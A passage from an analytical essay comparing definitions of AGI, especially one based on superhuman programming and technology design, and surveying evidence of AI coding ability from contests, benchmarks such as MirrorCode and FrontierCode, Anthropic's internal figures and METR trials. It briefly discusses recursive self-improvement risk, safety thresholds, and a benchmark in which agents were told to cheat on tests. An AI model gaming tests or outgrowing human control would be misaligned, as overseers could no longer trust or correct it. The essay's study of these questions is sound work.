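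It is also not an artificial superintelligence (ASI). They require an ASI to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. An ASI must do this across virtually every domain that people care about, which rules out systems like AlphaFold and AlphaGo.

They base their idea of intelligence on a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of their co-authors. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate it, but it explains their position, because excellence in two fields barely raises an average over so many tasks. The score rises continuously, so they see no need to say exactly where AGI begins.

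In interviews, Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has called a system that meets the lower threshold "Minimal AGI". He describes it as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that could also match the most exceptional human achievements. Most people can't program, so Minimal AGI needs hardly any programming ability, whereas the design definition requires more than anyone has. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

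### No human being would qualify

People are the standard example of general intelligence, so it seems strange for a definition of general intelligence to exclude them. The design definition excludes everyone if "superhuman" means better than the best person. If it means better than a typical professional, the definition still excludes most people. About half of all programmers meet the programming requirement, but few of them can also design technology better than a typical engineer, and a good nurse or historian meets neither requirement.

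*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes the same complaint about a different kind of definition, one that requires an AGI to be able to do anything that any human can do. Such a definition requires the system to be Einstein and every other genius at once, though it sounds like a requirement for ordinary human ability. The author mainly worries that if people call AGI a human-level milestone but set it higher than almost any human could reach, they will keep saying "it's not AGI" while AI becomes dangerous. The author suggests "weak AGI" for a system that reasons as well as an average person, "strong AGI" for one that can do everything an average person can do on a computer, and "superintelligence" for one that matches or surpasses the best people.

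The breadth definition is also partly open to this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, not just someone with a degree. Their sample questions ask for the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and most graduates would get some of these wrong. But a healthy graduate would lose only a few marks and would never get zero for memory, so the definition at least describes a recognisable person.

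Someone who prefers the design definition can reply that it is meant to pick out the AI that would change the world, not to describe what people and machines have in common. One commenter on the post defends it this way, arguing that most people can't do the things that make humanity interesting. The commenter adds that readers learned the term AGI from years of argument about machines that could kill everyone, so using it for an AI only as capable as an average person would mislead them. The author replies that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the *AI 2027* scenario attribute the catastrophe to superintelligence, not general intelligence.

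It seems best to give separate things separate names, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in a list of related concepts. Their "Recursive AI", for example, can carry out all AI research and development by itself and produce markedly better AI systems. This is close to what Good and Solomonoff had in mind, and it is much of the reason to care about superhuman programming. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. The reply about consequences is therefore a good reason to watch for AI that meets the design definition, but a poor reason to call it general. The imaginary programmer with 67% might already be designing its successor, so anyone who watched only the breadth score could miss the arrival of such AI.

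### Whether people are general

Some researchers reject the premise that people are general intelligences. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. People fail this test because existing AI systems can predict someone's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing, and no unaided person could learn to do either well.

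Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut these fibres in a baby and inserted a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A learning program that didn't rely on this arrangement wouldn't be affected by the scrambling.

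By this standard an AGI is a superintelligence, and Yampolskiy accepts that conclusion. But the standard is little use for deciding whether an actual machine is an AGI, since nobody could test the machine on everything that can be learned. Yampolskiy's view of the danger doesn't depend on this standard. He writes that an AI need only be superior to people "in a few strategic domains" to be dangerous, and others give much the same reason for watching programming and technology design.

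The word "unaided" is important in his argument. People can't tell from a retina whether someone smokes, but they have built systems that can. Human ability is vastly more general if we count what people can do with machines they build, and that added generality comes from programming and technology design. Whether we count such tools also affects how we judge an AI. A superhuman programmer that can't recognise musical notes could perhaps write a program that does. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably see this as another contortion that hides a weakness. A supporter of the design definition would see it as exactly what the definition is meant to capture, because, as Chalmers argued, a good enough builder can make something that has the skills it lacks.

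### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun has since helped to develop an alternative to AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence looks general to us only because we can't see our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. An ordinary computer can beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

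Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these and can in practice handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but the same limits apply to every physical machine, and Hassabis and Musk can fairly say that "general" never meant "able to solve every possible problem".

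Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a better goal. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. It needn't have all these skills at once. They measure SAI by how fast it learns new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end.

They expect the best systems to be specialists, saying that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry. They cite AlphaFold's success and the way some tasks interfere with one another when one model learns them all. They also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is weaker support than it sounds. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's point that it treats every conceivable problem as equally likely, while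 the problems we actually meet come from one universe and share a lot of structure.

Recent experience doesn't clearly favour specialists either. Genewein and colleagues list results from expensive runs of today's frontier models, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Goldfeder and colleagues can answer that large models often specialise internally, by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. But if specialised parts inside one broad model are enough, their argument is no longer a reason to build separate systems.

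SAI is closer to the design definition than any of the breadth definitions are. Both set a superhuman standard, and neither requires a machine to have the same mix of abilities as a person. An SAI could also learn to program and design technology better than people, and would then meet the design definition. A superhuman programmer and designer might not be an SAI, but it would count as one if it could build a specialist for any useful task and the specialist's skills counted as its own. Bensinger's definition of STEM-level AGI similarly relies on learning, but only within the sciences.

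SAI differs from the design definition mainly in judging a system by how quickly it learns rather than by how good its work is. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how quickly an SAI has to learn or what makes a task useful, so their proposal is more a direction for research than a threshold. An AI that became the world's best programmer and engineer through years of training on enormous amounts of data, and needed just as much time and data to learn bookkeeping, would meet the design definition but be a very poor SAI.

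## The view that no threshold marks general AI

The design definition and the breadth definitions set different thresholds for general AI, but some researchers think nothing much will happen when AI crosses any of them. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued this in May 2025 in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They accept the usual sceptical complaint that nobody agrees on what AGI means, but think it misses the point, because people would notice a momentous event without an agreed definition.

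They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had clearly worked once it exploded and which helped end a war quickly. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect. This doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Their longer paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

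### Abilities and effects

An AI's abilities change the economy only after people put them to use. Developers must build products, employees must learn to use them, firms must reorganise, and governments must work out the rules. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same with AI.

If a company announced an AI that designs better pumps than any engineer, a water utility would still own thousands of old pumps with years of life left in them, and its staff would know how to repair those. The utility would want to see the new design running somewhere else before buying any, and its customers wouldn't notice the announcement.

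OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that meeting this definition wouldn't guarantee mass unemployment, because once machines do a task cheaply, it loses much of its market value and people move to work that machines can't yet do.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about rivalry between countries. Hundreds of thousands of specialists work on AI, mostly in private companies, so no country can keep its methods secret for long. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If it takes decades to put AI to use, a lead of a few months hardly matters, and a country gains more by adopting AI well than by inventing it first.

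Kapoor and Narayanan also separate capability, which is a property of an AI system, from power, which depends on what people let the system do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described "powerful AI" as able to write difficult codebases from scratch, order materials and direct experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan count writing the code as a capability, and ordering materials and directing experiments as power that people could withhold. The design definition mentions only capabilities, so on their view a system could meet it and remain a tool. They expect businesses to supervise their AI out of self-interest, with regulation where that isn't enough. This part of their argument is weaker than the part about adoption, because one careless company could give a dangerous system too much freedom, whereas an economy changes slowly unless most firms hurry.

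Finally, they find a flaw in every way of defining AGI. If the definition depends on AI's effects on the world, nobody can apply it until the effects have happened. If it depends on human-like inner workings, nobody knows how to check for them. If it depends on behaviour, it usually turns into a benchmark that developers learn to beat without making anything useful. The design definition is mostly about behaviour, but it also shares the problem of definitions based on effects. They point out that whether an AI can outdo a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. An AI that designs heart implants would be hard to judge for a similar reason, because nobody knows how good an implant is until patients have lived with it.

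### The exception for self-improvement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced their new research organisation, STABL. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but neglect the obstacles. Defenders of existing professions and institutions are good at spotting obstacles but tend to treat them as permanent. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

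The tone has changed since 2025, when Kapoor and Narayanan called even a long-term transformation of the economy uncertain. The new essay describes advanced AI as "a transformative general-purpose technology" and predicts that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. Its central claim is still that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will.

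Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. If the gap is as wide as they think, "superhuman at programming" covers at least two achievements that could come years apart: writing programs that a computer can grade, and deciding what a large system should do. That is a reason to set two thresholds, but it doesn't show that either would be meaningless.

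Kapoor and Narayanan have always allowed one exception to this view, recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they doubted that AI could speed up its own development without limit, citing the cost of computing, the slow collection of real-world data and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. But they admitted that they could be wrong, that self-improvement might have sudden effects, and that the world needed early warning of it. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. By November, measuring progress towards self-improvement had become the first item on STABL's research agenda.

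The exception matters more for the design definition than for other definitions. Kapoor and Narayanan object that definitions of AGI fail to pick out self-improvement, since either could arrive without the other. That objection is fair when a definition gives credit for telling two musical notes apart, but it is much weaker when the definition singles out the abilities an AI would use to build its successor.

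### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

There is also a mathematical case against an absolute threshold. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning by itself. The speaker must also specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, how to score performance, and how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use. A system then has to satisfy nine conditions, including learning from experience and knowing how likely it is to succeed. The simplest is breadth:

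probability that the score on a random task is at least θ ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ (theta) is the pass mark and δ (delta) is the share of failures that the definition tolerates.

Majumdar proves that generality is relative to the mix of tasks tested. The proof compares a mix made up entirely of a task the system does well with one made up entirely of a task it does badly. For example, a system that solves every contest problem but botches every long maintenance job passes if all the tasks are contest problems and fails if they are all maintenance. The proof assumes only that the system does some tasks better than others and that the pass mark lies between the two scores.

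Majumdar also argues that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can reverse the verdict, but this overstates the theorem, which assumes that the system fails at least one task in the family and that the change is larger than δ. Suppose the definition tolerates 5% failures and the system fails 1% of the time. Adding more of a task it can't do reverses the verdict only once the addition makes up slightly more than 4% of the work. A tiny change is enough only if the system had barely passed. Still, a programmer's work could easily change by 4% in a year. A related theorem about robustness is wrong as stated, because the proof treats any chance of a bad result as disqualifying, although the condition allows a fixed share of bad results.

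Another theorem rules out any general procedure for certifying AGI. It applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can read the code of any possible program and always decide correctly whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no program can always determine whether another one sorts lists correctly. But programmers can prove that a particular sorting program works, and they can test a particular AI. If it completes 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the agreed mix without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 0.3% of such tasks. The AGI theorem also holds only if the tasks or the time allowed for them are unlimited, since otherwise a certifier could run every system on every task.

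Majumdar concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on an AI certifying that it or its successor is general. Good and Solomonoff did not rely on this, because their machines only have to become better at designing machines, which they can test by trying to design them.

A definition limited to programming and design is still relative to a choice of tasks, as the contest example shows. But a forecaster can satisfy Majumdar by stating the mix of tasks, since Majumdar calls AGI timelines a "category error" only when they leave the tasks and the scoring unspecified. The Automated Coder milestone comes close to stating the mix, because its tasks are whatever the coders at a leading AI company do. The mix is harder to state for technology design, because nobody can say how often devices that don't exist yet will come up.

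### Values in the definition

Choosing the mix also means deciding which tasks matter. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that, like health, both describes and evaluates. To call a kind of behaviour intelligent is partly to call it desirable, so anyone who defines AGI has to judge which abilities are worth having.

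OpenAI's definition counts only work that earns money. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should have to walk into an average American home and make coffee, a test that gives physical skill more importance than most definitions do. Two researchers wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI". They acknowledged that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so they must have considered those skills less important.

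Definitions that sound neutral also involve value judgements. The Google DeepMind researchers who published the 2023 scale with "superhuman" at the top said they wanted a common language for comparing systems. But they rejected a rival test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because it might encourage dangerous systems, which is a good reason but also a value judgement.

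The design definition treats creating machines as the mark of intelligence and leaves out nursing and teaching. It also gives an AI that will design anything on request the same credit as one that first asks whether the thing is worth building. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider giving them equal credit a choice too, and they can imagine preferring machines that dissent.

They want people to state such values, and more people to have a say in choosing them. They don't call the values themselves a flaw, so their argument is compatible with having a threshold. A doctor's definition of high blood pressure depends on which risks are worth treating, but it is still a number that nurses can check. Muehlhauser's forecasting table, with its openly chosen occupations and cost limits, already does much of what they ask. Their stronger complaint is that shared standards, once adopted, steer money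 and research towards whatever the standards measure. Blili-Hamelin and others have since argued in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim.

### AGI "went whooshing by"

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to say that AI had already passed the threshold for AGI. He was speaking on the Big Technology podcast, in an interview Alex Kantrowitz (2025) published as *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*. Kantrowitz noted that Altman had called GPT-5 smarter than people in almost every way, and asked whether that wasn't AGI.

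Altman said that the term was badly underdefined and proposed that everyone agree AGI "went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. In context, this was closer to a suggestion that people stop arguing about the word than to a claim about what OpenAI might have achieved, which is how Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* presented it. Altman said that some people thought AGI had arrived and others didn't, and he wanted a cleaner definition of superintelligence next time. He suggested a system that could do a better job than any person, even one with AI to help, as president of the United States, head of a major company or head of a large laboratory. Allowing the person to use AI is a useful condition for any definition with "superhuman" in it, because an engineer with AI tools is much harder to beat than one without.

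Altman also said "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter defines AGI. In January of the same year, TIME had quoted him as confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it".

Disagreement about whether AI has crossed a line is weak evidence that there is no line. Two people can disagree about whether a place is a city because one goes by population and the other by whether it has a royal charter, though each test has a definite answer. The disagreement about AGI was similar. Altman said that models still couldn't notice a weakness, learn, and return the next day able to do the task. Someone who considers that ability essential will say AGI hasn't arrived, while someone who cares about the share of office work a model can do may say it has.

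The lack of large effects is also ambiguous, because Kapoor and Narayanan would expect little to happen when AGI arrived, but little would also happen if it hadn't arrived. Altman's comments on how people used the models are more informative. Altman thought the models' economic value far exceeded what people had worked out how to get from them, because people were slow to change their habits, and admitted to working in much the same way as before. The head of a company that sells AI has an interest in saying that customers should use more of it, but the comments still support the argument from adoption. Altman made a partial exception for programmers, some of whom were becoming far more productive.

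### Why forecasts and safety rules still need a line

A forecast of general AI can't be proved wrong unless the forecaster says what would count as general AI. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 policy exercises in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. They also find that clearer definitions would settle only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. With a stated definition, people can at least tell which of their disagreements are about more than the meaning of the term.

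Safety rules support both camps to some extent. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie extra precautions to specific dangerous capabilities rather than to general intelligence. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that a declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act. But the companies do use thresholds, and one of Anthropic's is the ability to do AI research autonomously. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. The early-warning system that Kapoor and Narayanan want for self-improvement would also need a threshold for raising the alarm.

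Two things can be clearly different even if the boundary between them is vague. No particular minute separates day from night, yet nobody confuses noon with midnight, and drivers still have to switch their headlights on by a stated time. This is a reply to people who reject AGI because they can't say exactly where it starts, but not to Kapoor and Narayanan, who could accept a sharp line and still say that nothing sudden happens there.

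The best reply to them is that AI may not face such long delays. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began adopting it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must take as long, because software spreads almost instantly over the internet and capable systems "might compress these stages" by helping with their own deployment. They cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. But that figure shows how quickly people will try a chatbot, which is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one.

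A superhuman programmer and designer could shorten some delays more than others. It could build the products each industry needs, fit them to a firm's existing software, and draw up plans for a new factory, but it couldn't make a legislature vote sooner. It might shorten testing somewhat, since better simulations might replace some physical trials. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing, so they don't treat the length of the delay as fixed.

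AI companies will probably adopt new coding models soonest, because they can use them in their own research before selling them. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore little reason to expect a long gap between superhuman programming and faster AI research.

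## Whether AI already programs better than people

If superhuman programming would speed up AI research soon after it arrived, then how close AI already is to that level matters. Whether AI already programs better than people depends on how much of the job somebody else has done before the programming starts. Contest organisers define exactly what counts as a correct answer, but an engineer at a company may hear only that the network is slow, and has to decide what to fix, how to fix it and what to leave alone. AI now beats everyone at contest problems, but the evidence gets thinner and less favourable to AI as the work gets closer to ordinary engineering.

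### Contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the top programming contest for university students. Teams of three share one computer for five hours, and automatic tests check each solution. At the 2025 finals, the best human team solved 11 of the 12 problems and OpenAI's system solved all 12. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a group of general reasoning models. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions. GPT-5 alone would therefore have matched the best human team's total.

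The World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, are a harder test because they aren't limited to students. In the heuristic division, programmers get one open-ended task and try for the highest score. In the algorithm division, they find fast, exact solutions to difficult mathematical problems. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the heuristic division in 2025, narrowly beating an OpenAI model that had led for most of the ten hours. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

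A year later OpenAI's system won both the heuristic and algorithm divisions. It won the heuristic division easily, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. The system probably did not win by tuning its program to the visible test cases, because the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) provide for a final ranking on new ones. In the algorithm division the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. It needed about three hours for one problem and longer for another. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said its systems could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier.

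The AI beat the best individual programmers in an hours-long contest without internet access. The scoring does not account for how much computing power the AI used, and OpenAI's system included software for using more of it during the contest.

That extra computing can raise scores considerably. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models adapted to contests using 22,000 practice problems. The smaller model scored 130 points on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for school students. Special training raised this to 291. Letting the model generate, evaluate and refine many solutions raised it to 468, enough for a gold medal. The larger model attempted the 2026 problems under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants.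 It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27.

A system built for contests might be poor at other programming. OpenAI has said it didn't train its systems specifically for each competition, which makes their wins somewhat better evidence of general skill. But every contest problem can be finished in hours or a couple of days, and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards.

### Whole programs

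Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, tests whether AI can write much larger pieces of software. The AI gets a finished program that it can run but whose code it cannot see, along with the documentation and some example tests. It then has to write a new program that behaves exactly like the original. It can always find out what the program should do by running the original on any input, but it has to work out the new program's structure itself. The 25 programs to copy include tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and file compression.

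For each program, the AI's copy must produce exactly the same output as the original on all of hundreds or thousands of tests. The AI never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't succeed by storing a table of right answers. Epoch AI also runs the tests on a separate system without the original program, so the copy can't call it. The researchers also instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

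The best-known result involves gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the AI was between 6 and 49 times as fast. At $50 an hour, even the two-week estimate comes to $4,000, about 16 times what the AI cost. The range of speeds includes the thirtyfold advantage that the Superhuman Coder milestone requires. But that milestone compares the AI with the best engineer at a leading company and covers every coding task in AI research.

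The human figure is an estimate whose upper end is more than eight times its lower end. The best AI copies of gotree also failed one of the 2,001 tests, for an obscure command that edits dates. They therefore did not solve the task under the benchmark's own rule, although Epoch AI's description of them as near-perfect seems fair.

Memorisation is a bigger worry, because the original programs are open source and the models had probably seen the code in training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that AI rebuilt several programs it showed no sign of memorising, and failed on some it seemed to remember. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the results, but it may have helped with some.

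MirrorCode also shows the value of letting an AI work for a long time. Many coding benchmarks stop a model after it has spent between $1 and $10. A single attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the AI worked for 19 days without human help. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark when it came out, solving 56% of the tasks.

However, few engineers receive a working copy of the program they are supposed to write. Such a copy shows what the software should do in every case, including those no customer would think to mention. MirrorCode supports the claim that AI can build a medium-sized program from an exact description much faster and more cheaply than a typical engineer, but it is much weaker evidence about programs that nobody has described exactly.

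### Code that other people will maintain

The people who maintain a software project often reject code that works, for example because it duplicates something the project already has, ignores the project's conventions, or fixes a bug in one place and leaves it in another. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that tries to measure whether maintainers would accept an AI's work. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are informal, and the AI has to infer much of what the maintainers want from the existing code.

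The developers also wrote the marking criteria, some of which are essential. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted share of the marks. In October 2026 the leading models scored as follows on the new benchmark and on the previous version:

| Model | New version (2.0) | Previous version (1.1) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
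| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

The new tasks' reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, in codebases that are 25% bigger. The two best models scored about ten points lower on these tasks and the other two about twenty, so a model that nearly matches the leaders on smaller changes can be well behind them on bigger ones. The published results don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest models by November, which would presumably do better.

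Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it isn't a neutral judge of what coding agents need to be good at. The scores measure AI against an ideal, not against a typical professional, who might also lose a lot of marks. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project actually accepted, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the originals. An AI agent checking the tasks even found a security hole in code a project was already using. A score of 45.5% is therefore good evidence that AI often falls short of what careful maintainers want, but it doesn't show that AI is worse than most programmers.

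Maintaining software also means changing it repeatedly, so early mistakes can cause trouble later. Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data, runs a benchmark of 36 problems in which agents keep extending a program through a series of checkpoints, 196 in all. The four top-ranked entries, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved only 14% to 16% of the checkpoints by the strictest standard. They solved 66% to 74% when only the core requirements counted.

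So the agents usually got the main new feature working but seldom got everything right. Of these tests, this one is closest to the year of maintenance that would distinguish a good engineer from a contest winner, although about five checkpoints per problem is far fewer changes than a year would bring. This test, too, lacks the human scores needed to compare AI with people.

### Inside an AI company

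Benchmarks can't show how much AI contributes to real projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company's own figures up to the middle of 2026:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025 its share was in the low single digits.
- The typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
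- Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier.
- Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree.

The share of code Claude writes is not its share of the work, because engineers who hand it most of their typing still decide what they want and review what they get. Lines of code also don't measure work very well. If output per engineer rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the whole 2024 output, yet engineers who have mostly stopped typing probably don't write more by hand than before. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the code not credited to Claude includes some generated automatically by other tools. It says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement"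 of the real gain in productivity.

The 76% success rate is more informative because it covers vague problems. In one example, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. It finished in about two hours what would normally take a person two or three days.

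But another copy of Claude judges each session, counting it as a success if it clearly succeeded and the user didn't have to correct anything. A session with a mistake that nobody notices for a month would therefore count as a success. The mix of tasks also changes as engineers learn what Claude is good at. Without a comparable figure for people, the 76% success rate can't show that Claude is better than Anthropic's engineers at such problems.

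The evidence on quality suggests that people and AI miss different things. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. When the company ran the same tool on old changes, which good engineers had written, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. But people at the company evidently don't trust Claude enough to stop reviewing its code, and their review has become a new bottleneck because they can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

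### How much faster programmers become

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because research by METR found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

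*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

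METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new recruits 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. A fourfold gain on the same work would mean 75% less time, which is far outside both intervals.

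METR doesn't trust these numbers either. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers refused to join, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was hard to tell how long a task had taken.

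The trials and the survey can both be right, because they covered different people using different tools. The developers in the trials used AI from 2025, mostly on projects they knew well. Anthropic's staff used a much stronger model several months later and were colleagues of the people who had built it.

The first trial gives a rough idea of how wrong people's impressions can be. Developers who thought tasks took 0.8 times as long actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their real gain was about 2.7 times rather than the four times they reported. There is no strong reason to expect the same error in a different company a year later, but an error of that size would be too small to explain all of a large reported gain.

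Faster engineers don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate in late 2026, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising.

Uplift is also weak evidence of whether AI programs better than people. An engineer could get a fourfold gain from an AI that does three-quarters of the work at an ordinary standard and leaves the rest to the engineer.

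### Tasks that take a person a week

METR's time horizons come closer to a direct comparison, because people have attempted many of the same tasks. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. An increase from 12 hours to 40 between February and September is about 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

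An AI with a time horizon of a week succeeds on about half of week-long tasks overall, but its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could therefore rely on such a system for some jobs but not for others of the same length.

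METR compares AI with people who are new to each project, so an AI could match them and still be much worse than a colleague who knows the codebase well. METR also found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a test of AI involves plenty of programming, so a model that can write nearly any program may still be bad at choosing which programs would be useful.

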